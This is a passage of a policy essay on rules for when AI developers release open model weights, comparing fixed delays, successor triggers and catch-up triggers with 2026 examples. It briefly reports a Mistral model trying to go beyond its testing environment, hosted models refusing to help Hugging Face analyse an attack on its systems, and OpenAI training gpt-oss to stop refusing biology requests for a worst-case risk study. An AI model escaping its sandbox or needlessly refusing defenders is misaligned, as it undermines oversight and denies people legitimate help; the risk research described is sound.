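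### Eleven days, twelve days and twenty-three days

The gaps in 2026 were much shorter. The Hindustan Times reported that Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and would publish the weights "later this month". Moonshot published them on 27 July. The newspaper mentioned no safety reason for the gap, and Moonshot does not appear to have given one.

Moonshot did much the same with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that hosted access began on 23 October and the weights came out on 4 November. A Chinese report, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives 24 October and 5 November and adds that Moonshot kept the commitment it had made at launch. The one-day difference probably comes from time zones, and a rule can avoid this ambiguity by specifying one. This time Moonshot did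 take a safety step in training, removing cybersecurity data to limit malicious use, but the twelve-day wait was not part of that measure.

Mistral opened the preview of Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. Whether that was on time depends on which Mistral statement sets the deadline. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* says that the company confirmed 27 October, which would make the release two days late. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* gives the end of October, a deadline that Mistral met. In its own list of product changes, Mistral gave no date and wrote only that open weights were "coming soon".

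Mistral did some safety work in the three weeks before release, but safety was not a condition for release. The company had announced the date before testing began, without saying what result would change it. It said it would test the model in real conditions, and it gave selected developers, security firms and government agencies a version with fewer restrictions and more cyber features. It also continued training the model. After the release, Mistral reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, compared with about 95% for the preview. The improvement matters mostly for casual users, who are less likely to remove the refusals.

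According to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said that the model had already tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that the company had expected this and prevented it. He may well be right, but outsiders had no way to know how serious an escape attempt would have to be for Mistral to postpone the release.

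### How much capability a month represents

A fixed period covers more progress in some years than in others. One measure of progress is the length of task that a model can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every d months, then over a lag of L months it grows by the factor

**F = 2^(L/d)**

A six-month lag corresponds to a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, if the doubling time is four months, and 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, if it is seven months. The table shows the factors for other lags at both assumed rates, including the lags of the models above.

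| Lag | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (Kimi K3) | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| 23 days (Mistral Large 4) | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| Six months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 264 days (GPT-2's wait) | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| One year | 8 | 3.3 |

Suppose a model was the best available at its launch, its weights are opened six months later, and by then the best hosted model can complete 20-hour tasks. The newly opened model can complete tasks of about 7 hours if progress is fast and about 11 hours if it is slower. The same six-month delay therefore leaves people who depend on open weights further behind when the field is moving quickly.

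A rule writer who wants to fix the gap instead of the date can rearrange the formula to L = d × log₂F. Opening a model once the longest task has doubled requires a lag of four months at the faster rate and seven at the slower. Keeping the factor at 2.8 requires six and ten and a half months respectively. Because the doubling time is an estimate and can change during the wait, the rule must specify whose estimate counts and when the developer must update it.

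The factor does not measure how dangerous the older model is. A model that could break into a hospital's network at launch can still do so six months later, however much more capable the newest models are, unless the hospital has improved its defences.

Under a fixed delay, the models released each year are also stronger. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, a model opened under a six-month rule can complete tasks eight times as long as one opened a year earlier, but hospitals and factories won't install patches eight times as fast. A developer that chose six months because it was long enough for one model would therefore need to reconsider the period for later ones.

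A model can also change during the lag between its preview and the release of its weights. When the public preview of Mistral Large 4 opened, the model scored 28% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks carried out through a computer's command line. The version that Mistral published three weeks later scored 41%, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

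### Advantages and costs of a known date

A date is easy to check without access to the developer's tests or trust in its judgement. *Welcome Le Chonk*, a Hugging Face post by merve (2026), carries the date 29 October, and anyone could see whether the files were there. A contract can also specify a date, as some software licences do when they switch to open terms on a stated day.

Advance notice is useful because large models take preparation to run. IT之家 puts the files of Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, and says that consumer graphics cards can hardly run it. Commey counts effective access from the day a person has both the weights and whatever else is needed to use them. A university that knows the release date can reserve servers for it, but a criminal group can do the same and may have more money than the volunteers who maintain a piece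 of software. A date announced long in advance could therefore give well-funded attackers a head start over defenders on the day of release.

A near and certain date may reduce theft, however. In Commey's model, the more an adversary values access, the more it spends on finding a substitute. If the weights will be public in three weeks, stealing them gives an adversary only three weeks of early use. Commey's adversaries don't adjust to the release date, so this is an extension of the model and not one of its results. The effect would weaken with longer delays, since a year's exclusive use might be worth a great deal to an intelligence agency.

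Customers can also plan around a fixed date, and may put off buying hosted access if they expect it to be cheaper after the release. The Hindustan Times reported that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (the units in which providers measure text) for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18. Competitors can also publish first. Lambert noted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open while Mistral was still preparing its own. A developer under such pressure may want to shorten its wait, but a binding minimum period would prevent it.

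The main drawback of a fixed period is that nothing learned during the wait affects the release date, unless somebody has the power to stop the release. With GPT-2, larger models published by others removed much of the reason to wait, but the model was weak enough that the extra weeks probably did little harm. Ignoring such evidence would do more harm with a model that could help an attacker or a hospital's security team.

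### Keeping the date but not the promise

Vague wording makes a date much less useful. xAI promised to open a model in "about six months", which leaves unclear whether a seven-month wait would break the promise. If "about six months" means five to seven months, something that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of 2.4 to 3.4 during the delay. Companies also describe models as open before anyone can download them. Mistral called Large 4 an "open-weight" model in its changelog on the day the preview opened, 23 days before the weights were public.

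A developer can also publish less than it promised. If OpenAI had promised "GPT-2's weights" by a certain date, it could have met the wording by releasing the smallest version, which had about a twelfth of the largest version's parameters. When AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company, announced a text generator in 2019, it released only a variant with 345 million parameters. A company could also publish only a compressed copy, which needs less hardware but may perform worse. Mistral published a compressed copy alongside the full one.

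Some reductions improve safety, which makes them harder to judge. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to resist misuse without the filters of a hosted service. Many observers suspected that this training had damaged the model, because it came out after the hosted Muse Spark 1.3. Lambert thinks it more likely that Meta started from the older version 1.2 and that the safety training lowered the model's score on a general performance index by about one point. Outsiders had to guess because they could not tell which hosted model to compare it with.

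Moonshot disclosed more about Kimi K3.1 Pro, reporting that the final model solved 81% of the problems in a cybersecurity test, against 90.5% for a version without its restrictions. Readers could see what Moonshot had tried to reduce and by how much, although the test is Moonshot's own and outsiders cannot repeat it.

A rule can allow such changes and still prevent a developer from publishing a poor copy. A clause along these lines would do it, with numbers that each developer would have to set for itself:

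> The developer will publish the complete, uncompressed weights of version 2.0 no later than 180 days after the first day on which any member of the public could use that version through a hosted service, under any name. Days are counted in Coordinated Universal Time. Before publication the developer may change the weights only to reduce dangerous capabilities or strengthen safeguards. It must describe each change and show that the published model scores at most three points below the hosted one on the tests in the annex. The safety board may extend the period once, by up to 60 days, if it publishes its reasons and a new date before the period ends.

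The annex should list ordinary tasks such as translation and programming, so that the developer can still lower the model's scores on dangerous ones. Outsiders can run the same tests on the hosted model and the download if the developer keeps the hosted version available long enough. They should save the hosted model's answers during the wait in case the developer withdraws it too soon.

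## Release of a stronger successor

A successor trigger opens a model's weights once its developer has released a stronger model. No one has to forecast how fast the field will move, and the developer gives up its second-best product instead of its best. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has described this as his general approach to its Grok models. But the developer controls the release of the successor, so the rule's effectiveness depends almost entirely on how it defines one.

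### What counts as a successor

The successor should be a model that the developer trained itself. Customers can get other companies' models inside Grok products. In October 2026, Musk announced that xAI's Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the rival company Anthropic (Constantin, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, 2026). In December, OpenAI agreed to keep supplying its models to Grok Build, a coding tool that belongs to xAI's parent company, SpaceX (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models*, 2026). If xAI counted one of these models as a successor and opened its best Grok model, it would still be giving away the best model of its own.

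A rule that releases a model's weights once a "stronger" successor is out needs to name the tests and require both models to take them under the same conditions. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* notes that the two models ran at different effort settings, which govern how much work a model puts into an answer. A developer could also make a new model beat its predecessor by running the two at different settings.

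The tests also have to cover the ability that justified withholding the model. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a successor trained the same way could be better at most things but worse at finding security flaws. Defenders who moved to it would have a weaker tool than the one attackers could download.

How widely available the successor must be is harder to settle. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which customers can use for specialised cybersecurity and biomedical work only after passing verification. A day later Musk said that Grok 4.8 would go first to "Bot users", without saying who was eligible or when everyone else would get it. If a lag is meant to protect revenue, a model that most customers can't buy hasn't replaced the old one. If it is meant to help defenders, some of them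 may already have the restricted model, but a hospital outside the programme does not. General availability is the safer condition for both purposes.

The rule could also require the developer to retire the older model first. That would let a reluctant developer delay the release for years by selling the old model to a handful of customers. "Retired" is also ambiguous. xAI withdrew Grok 4 from its own API on 15 May 2026, but customers of Oracle's cloud service had until 15 August, according to Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*. Retirement works better as a second trigger, whether or not a successor exists, because a developer that has stopped selling a model can hardly claim to need the income. The exception is a model that the developer withdrew because it was dangerous.

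Five releases from 2026 show the effects of these choices. The OpenAI and Anthropic models are included only as test cases, since neither company is known to have promised to release those models' weights.

| Kind of release | Example | Does it count as a successor? |
|---|---|---|
| Point release | Grok 4.7, after Grok 4.6 | Yes, if it wins by the required margin |
| Cheaper model | Claude Opus 5.5, compared with Claude Fable 5.1 | No, because Anthropic called it comparable, not stronger |
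| Another product line | GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with GPT-6 Astra | Only if it beats Astra on the named tests |
| Selected customers only | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not until it is generally available |
| Shelved before release | GPT-6.1 Astra | No |

A version number is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Grok 4.7 had a new base model, larger than Grok 4.6's, ran twice as fast and cost half as much, according to CoinGape's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI Releases Grok 4.7 Ahead of New OpenAI, Anthropic Models*, which relied on the company's own announcement. A low price doesn't disqualify a successor. Opus 5.5 fails the test against Fable 5.1 only because it matches that model without beating it.

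Names are no more reliable across product lines. When xAI retired its coding model grok-code-fast-1, it sent customers to grok-build-0.1, which it described as significantly better at programming. The version number 0.1 doesn't indicate that the model is a replacement. OpenAI's Sol models have higher numbers than Astra, its flagship, but that doesn't show they are stronger. Companies that resell models publish lists of replacements, such as Databricks' *retired models policy*, which directs users of GPT-5 to GPT-6.1 Sol. These lists show customers which model to use next, so a rule writer can use them as evidence that a model has been superseded, but not as a ranking.

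A shelved successor is the most awkward case. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. If OpenAI had promised to open the weights of GPT-6 Astra after releasing its successor, counting the shelved model would open them even though neither customers nor outside defenders had anything stronger. Not counting it would keep GPT-6 Astra closed for as long as the safety problem lasted, while OpenAI could go on using the stronger model internally. The shelved model still should not count, because a company should not have to choose between releasing a model it considers unsafe and breaking a promise about another. A maximum delay can limit the wait.

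### What xAI promised and what it published

When Musk first promised to open Grok's weights, on 11 March 2024, he said xAI would do it within a week and didn't tie the release to a successor. xAI published the weights six days later. That was roughly four months after the model's initial release, according to Futurism. xAI's *grok-1* repository shows an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

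Musk introduced the successor rule with Grok 3, which he announced on 17 February 2025. Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025) quoted him calling the model "an order of magnitude more capable than Grok 2". According to The Independent, he said xAI's general approach was to open the last version once the next was "fully out". For Grok 2, he said, that meant waiting until Grok 3 was "mature and stable", probably within a few months. These conditions differ because a model can be fully out as soon as everyone can use it, but only its developer can say when it is mature. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* took the statement to mean that the weights would be released shortly.

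xAI released the weights about six months later, on the weekend of 23 August 2025. It had already released Grok 4 by then, so Grok 2 was two generations old. The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (2025) reported that Musk called the opened model Grok 2.5 and "our best model last year". The repository, xAI's *Grok 2*, describes it only as a model that xAI trained and used in 2024. The files take up about 500 gigabytes, and running the model requires eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each.

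xAI also attached stricter terms than it had to Grok 1. Research and non-commercial use are free, but the licence forbids using the model to develop or train other large models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. A successor rule that says only "open" leaves the developer free to choose terms like these.

In the same post, Musk promised to open Grok 3 "in about 6 months", tying its release to a date instead of to the release of a successor. Under his earlier rule, Grok 3 was already close to release because Grok 4 had come out the month before (Alomar, *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*). The new promise was clearer but probably meant a later release.

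The six months ended in February 2026. On 8 February, less than a week after SpaceX bought xAI, someone asked on X whether xAI would open Grok 3, and Musk answered "Yes". He was only repeating his pledge, though TechBriefly described the answer as fulfilling it.

xAI does not appear to have published the weights since. It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* found no sign of Grok 3 on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, months after the promised date. xAI had stopped offering the model through its API on 15 May. Its notice to customers, xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, explains prices and replacements but does not mention weights. By the start of December the promise was more than nine months overdue, and no reading of "about 6 months" stretches to fifteen.

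| Model | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 1 | March 2024: within a week | Weights published after six days |
| Grok 2 (or 2.5) | February 2025: once Grok 3 was mature, probably within a few months | Weights published in August 2025 |
| Grok 3 | August 2025: in about six months; repeated in February 2026 | Withdrawn from xAI's API in May 2026, with no known release of the weights |

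The successor condition has also been met, on any fair reading. xAI now answers requests for Grok 3 with Grok 4.3, which it called the "most intelligent model we have ever built" when it made the switch. Since xAI trusts Grok 4.3 with all of Grok 3's API traffic, the newer model is mature by the company's own standards. Yet users can no longer get Grok 3 through xAI's API, and they cannot download its weights.

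xAI did open other things in the meantime. In January 2026 it published the code that ranks posts on X, and on 15 July the code of Grok Build. Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026) attributes the July release mainly to complaints that the tool had uploaded users' private files. It's FOSS calls the overall record mixed, which seems fair. Grok 1's deadline was a week away when Musk set it, and xAI met it. The longer promise about Grok 3 had to survive new products and a new owner.

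### Muse Spark and the 43 days

Meta's release of Muse Spark followed a similar order, although Meta never presented it as a rule. The first Muse Spark appeared in April 2026 with closed weights. On 10 August Meta promised to open version 1.2, then its most advanced model. It released the stronger version 1.3 on 2 September. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that day that Meta still planned to publish the weights of 1.2 and had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3. Meta released the promised weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, 66 days after the promise and 43 days after the release of 1.3.

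The model Meta promised in August was its best at the time, but it was second best when Meta released it in October. People outside Meta can't tell from this one case whether the company waited for 1.3 on purpose. Meta was also giving the model extra safety training and checking it against its own release thresholds, and that work may have set the date.

Version 1.3 will be a better test of whether Meta follows a successor rule. Under such a rule, Meta would open the weights of 1.3 some time after releasing a stronger model, but it has not committed to doing so. A university that planned its research around getting those weights would be relying on one earlier example.

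The text of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives no version number for the opened model, although the file name of its illustration contains "muse-spark-1-2". Under a written rule, someone would have to confirm which model had been superseded and which one had come out, and an image's file name is weak evidence for that.

### Why the older model is cheaper to give up

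Once a better model is on sale, many of the customers who pay for the best will move to it. The older model then earns less, so releasing its weights costs the developer less. TechRadar listed possible benefits to the company, including goodwill, free improvements from independent developers and perhaps more subscribers for the newest model. The lower cost makes a promise to release the weights easier to keep, so a developer may accept a successor rule but refuse a fixed period, which could expire while the model was still its main source of income.

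Opening a superseded model still has some commercial cost. People who would have rented a cheap hosted model may run the open one instead, and competitors can study it or build on it. xAI's ban on using Grok 2 to train other large models suggests that the company still saw something to protect in a model two generations old. Grok 3 is a more serious problem for the argument. xAI no longer sells it through its own API, so publishing the weights should cost very little, but xAI still hasn't published them. Preparing a release takes staff time, and it may not happen if nobody is responsible for it, even when the cost is low.

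The other argument for a successor rule is that it helps defenders. When the developer releases the older model's weights, attackers can run that model without supervision, but defenders can already use a stronger one through the developer's service. Landolt and colleagues found that defenders benefit from a gap in capability between the two sides, and a successor rule appears to create one. A software maintainer could use the new model to search for flaws in their code before criminals had unrestricted use of the old one.

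But the gap exists only if defenders can use the successor for defence. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack on its systems, and stronger models would have been no more use if they had also refused. Attackers can also open accounts to use the hosted successor, and a better model may find flaws faster than anyone can repair them.

### What a new model leaves unchanged

The release of a successor shows only how the two models compare. The older one may still be unsafe to publish, because both could be far above the level at which open weights would be dangerous.

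A successor rule also compares the older model with the developer's newer one, but marginal risk depends on what people can already download. A successor that stays on its developer's servers doesn't change that. Meta described Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model to date, even though Meta had a stronger model. A developer that leads the field could follow a successor rule and still put out the most capable open model in the world with each release. Its older model might be ordinary among hosted models and still give a criminal group something it could not have had before.

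A successor rule also opens the weights sooner when the developer releases models faster. Grok 4 followed Grok 3 after about five months. Grok 4.5 appeared on 8 July 2026 and Grok 4.6 followed 35 days later, on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Grok 4.7 came just over a month later. If every numbered version counts as a successor, the delay has shrunk from months to weeks, though nobody decided that defenders needed less time.

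At the baseline rates in Commey's formula for the chance of a real head start, a five-month delay gives defenders a chance of about 0.55 of finishing before an attacker has the capability, and a 35-day delay gives them about 0.20. This calculation generously assumes that defenders get the model on launch day and that attackers cannot use it until the weights come out. Comparing a whole generation with a point release exaggerates the acceleration, but a loosely worded rule would make that comparison.

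Brooks, who objects to keeping open models behind the frontier, might welcome the shorter lag. But the developer's launch schedule is a bad way to time a delay meant to protect people, since companies launch models when they are ready to sell them or when a competitor has just launched one.

### Gaming the definition in both directions

A developer may want to open a model early, perhaps to undercut a competitor that sells something similar. If the rule forbids this until a successor exists, the developer can release a slightly retrained version, report a small gain on a favourable test and publish the older weights the same day. Because new versions appear every month, outsiders might not notice that this one was released partly to satisfy the rule.

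A developer that would rather never open the weights has more options:

- It can improve the hosted model continuously under the same name, so that no successor ever appears.
- It can call the new model a preview, or limit it to selected customers.
- It can start a new product line and claim that the old model has no successor in its own line.
- It can say that the successor is not yet mature, a judgement that Musk's wording left entirely to xAI.

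A loosely worded promise can also leave a model unreleased without any bad intent by the developer. Musk spoke of opening "the last version". Once Grok 4.7 is out, the last version is Grok 4.6, and someone reading the phrase literally could conclude that Grok 3 no longer qualifies. Each model therefore needs its own release trigger that stays in force however many versions follow.

Most of these tricks depend on names or on comparing each version with the one just before it. The rule can instead ignore names and compare every new model with the withheld one, so that a developer can't use a trivial update to open the weights early or a series of small updates to keep them closed. Suppose a successor must fail at least 25% fewer test questions than the withheld model, and each point release fails 10% fewer than its predecessor. Failures have fallen by only 19% after two releases but by 27%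 after three, so the third release counts as the successor even if the developer calls it a minor update. At one release every 35 days, that takes 105 days.

Requiring a successor to reduce failures by a set fraction, such as a quarter, works better than requiring it to score a fixed number of points higher. If the older model scores 97%, no successor can beat it by five points. The test still has to be hard enough to measure the difference. On 400 questions, a model that scores 97% fails 12 and a successor with a quarter fewer failures fails 9, a difference that could easily be luck. A test on which the older model fails at least 30% of the questions avoids most of this problem.

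A definition might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

> A successor to version 2.0 is any model trained by the developer, whatever its name, price or product line, that has been generally available for 30 consecutive days. At equal effort settings, it must fail at least 25% fewer of the annex's general tasks than version 2.0, and it must not fail more of the defensive security tasks. An update to a hosted model counts as a new model. If the developer stops selling version 2.0 before a successor exists, the trigger occurs on the day sales stop, unless the developer withdrew the model for a published safety reason. The developer's duty to open version 2.0 continues after later models appear.

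The 30-day requirement prevents a developer from triggering the release by launching a successor briefly and then withdrawing it. The security tasks cover the case where a successor is better in general but worse for defenders. A developer could still weaken its new model on those tasks to avoid the trigger, but it would then have to sell that model to customers who may want the ability.

No definition of "successor" can make a developer release one, or slow down a developer that releases too many. A maximum wait before opening the older model's weights addresses the first problem, and a minimum wait addresses the second. Opening the weights still requires separate evidence that the older model is safe to publish.

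Outsiders can easily see that a new model is on sale, but to check that it is stronger, they need access to both models at the same time. xAI's API no longer allows this for Grok 3. Since 15 May 2026, it has answered requests for "grok-3" with Grok 4.3, so a comparison of the two would find them equal. The rule should therefore require the developer to keep the exact older version available to testers until someone has run the comparison, and after that to return an error instead of another model's answers.

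## Defining when open models have caught up

A catch-up trigger compares a withheld model with models that anyone can already download, rather than with its developer's next model, as a successor trigger does. The argument for it holds in the simplest case but depends on premises that need separate checks in the rule.

### The argument and its premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. An openly available model is as capable as the withheld one.
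2. The people who would misuse the withheld model can use the open one instead.
3. The withheld model gives them nothing that the open one does not.
4. Opening the withheld model therefore adds little risk.

People who make the argument often leave out the third premise.

As under a successor rule, the comparison has to cover the ability that justified withholding the model. An average over many tests could hide a shortfall in that ability, because a better score in translation could offset a worse one in security. The rule should name the dangerous abilities and require open models to match the withheld model on each.

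It should also compare what the models can do after someone has modified them. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, as published, scored zero on a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version OpenAI had trained to comply, and to be better at biology, scored above the company's estimate for human experts. A comparison based on the published version's score would have greatly underestimated gpt-oss's ability to replace a withheld model.

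The second premise depends on the actor, and Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds. The last column below is an inference from their descriptions.

| Actor | What they can do | What would probably be an adequate substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run models as they find them, with tools that others have published | An open model that runs on a home computer or that someone hosts cheaply |
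| Skilled developers | Adapt a model on one machine | An open model small enough for that machine |
| Professional teams | Retrain a whole model and build software around it | A somewhat weaker open model that they can improve |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on money, data and computing power comparable to a developer's | Almost any strong open model, or one of their own |

Professional teams also affect ordinary users, who can run the versions those teams alter and republish. An open model that ordinary users could not substitute for the withheld one may therefore become a substitute for them a month later, even though its developer has changed nothing.

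Zhang proposes describing an adversary by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. He wants developers to settle the description before they run any tests. In a catch-up rule, this also prevents a committee from waiting until after the tests to pick an adversary for whom the existing open model is good enough.

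The second premise can fail because of hardware, even when two models have identical scores. The larger version of gpt-oss fits on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.4 terabytes in compressed form, would need 18 such 80-gigabyte processors just to hold it. If a withheld model matched Kimi's abilities but fitted on one processor, opening its weights would give those abilities to many people who can't run Kimi.

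Those people could rent hardware or pay a company that hosts Kimi, so the point is weaker but still holds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) observes that a hosting company knows which models its customers run and may cooperate with developers on monitoring. For someone who wants to avoid notice, a hosted copy is a poorer substitute than a model on their own machine.

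The third premise can fail because two equally good models may succeed at different tasks. Suppose one model solves a share p of some set of tasks and another solves a share q. If their failures are independent, someone who has both can solve

**1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)**

If two models each solve 60% of tasks and their failures are independent, at least one of them will solve 84%. If they fail at exactly the same tasks, the figure stays at 60%. Real pairs probably fall in between. The gain also requires a way to tell which answer is right, which is easier for an attack on software, where the program either breaks or doesn't, than for a biological procedure that someone would have to try in a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues list combining gpt-oss with other models among the untested methods that might have improved its performance. They add that one model could also be more useful than another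 with the same scores if it is easier to adapt or invents facts less often.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

The argument is a claim about marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues assess how much open models add to the risk of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or existing technologies such as web search, in six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
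3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Their own preliminary analysis found a low marginal risk for automated searches for security flaws and a considerable one for fake sexual images of real people. The finding on security flaws dates from February 2024, when they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to search for them, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. But because marginal risk can differ this much between types of misuse, a single verdict on a model is too coarse.

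The result also depends on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow several, including hypothetical ones. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that an earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers mentioned closed models and pre-existing technologies. A catch-up trigger uses a competitor's open model as the baseline, and a model published last month is a pre-existing technology only in a loose sense.

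The main choice of baseline for such a trigger is between today's open models and a world without open models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of attack would cause 10 units of harm a year without open models, causes 14 with today's, and would cause 15 after one more release. The release adds 1 unit to today's harm and brings the total added by open models to 5.

Both figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. A developer deciding about one model can't withdraw the others, so its choice would change only the 1 unit. A government or industry body setting a rule for everyone needs to consider the 5 units as well, because its rule will also govern later releases.

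Closed models are a weak baseline for judging a permanent release of weights, because a provider can correct or withdraw a hosted service, but nobody can do either with opened weights. People still get harmful help from hosted services, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe.

Kapoor and colleagues say that their marginal risk framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risk or to count what is lost by keeping a model closed. That omission matters a good deal for a catch-up trigger. Once an adequate open substitute exists, the hospital's security team has it too, so release brings less benefit as well as less risk. Release may still bring worthwhile benefits, such as competition between suppliers or research on that particular model, but a developer can't claim the full benefits of openness while counting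 only the marginal harm.

### OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is the best-documented use of this reasoning. The company had planned to publish the weights in mid-July 2025. A few days before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and that he did not know how long this would take (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). His colleague Aidan Clark explained, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model later. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August. It had not offered a hosted version earlier, so the postponement was not a lag between hosted and open release.

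OpenAI asked whether an adversary could train gpt-oss further to reach the level it calls "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. High is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

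Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI acted as the adversary by training versions of gpt-oss that did not refuse requests and were as capable as they could make them in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who had a good training system and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They compared the biology version with three open models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High.

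| Biology test | Against open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | About equal to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a threat | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting procedures that are not online | Clearly better than all three | Worse |
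| Four tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | About equal on average |

The third open model was Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio didn't test it or Kimi K2 because both came out after SecureBio had finished, so the open-model baseline changed while OpenAI was still measuring against it.

The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The adapted model scored slightly higher on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. No model succeeded in simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching a program's code in private, but would probably expose an attacker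 on a live network.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the adapted model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues found that the release might add slightly to the biological capability of existing open models, without significantly advancing it. For cybersecurity they compared the model only with o3, so this half of the decision depended on how capable gpt-oss was, not on whether open models had caught up.

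OpenAI acknowledged a bias in its biology comparison. It trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible but tested rival open models without doing the same to them. This made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over its rivals than it was, which is an error on the cautious side. A developer eager to publish could do the reverse by working harder to draw out its rivals' abilities than its own model's.

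METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release. It made 17 recommendations, which OpenAI limited to changes feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR counted eight. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations.

OpenAI only partly addressed one request, which was for clear criteria for High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or the reasons for them. This matters because the safety finding depends on two claims, that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 and that o3 was below High. Outsiders can examine the first claim in the published results but can't check the second, which was not obvious because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline in three of OpenAI's four biology tests.

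Petropoulos and colleagues criticised the decision for relying on "a moving target" and on internal frameworks, without external oversight. The point about oversight needs some qualification, because outside reviewers improved the tests, but OpenAI alone made the decision. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, removed one passage at OpenAI's request and did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. It also noted that the study left out some routes to harm, such as a biology company extensively retraining the model for legitimate purposes and then publishing the result.

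### How written rules phrase the condition

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) contains a related condition, although it covers safeguards in general, not the opening of weights. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

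The clause is permissive, and OpenAI decides whether each condition holds. OpenAI did not need the clause for gpt-oss, which it had judged to be below High. For a model at or above that level, the requirement to stay more protective than the rival would be hard to meet with open weights, because people who download them can remove the safeguards.

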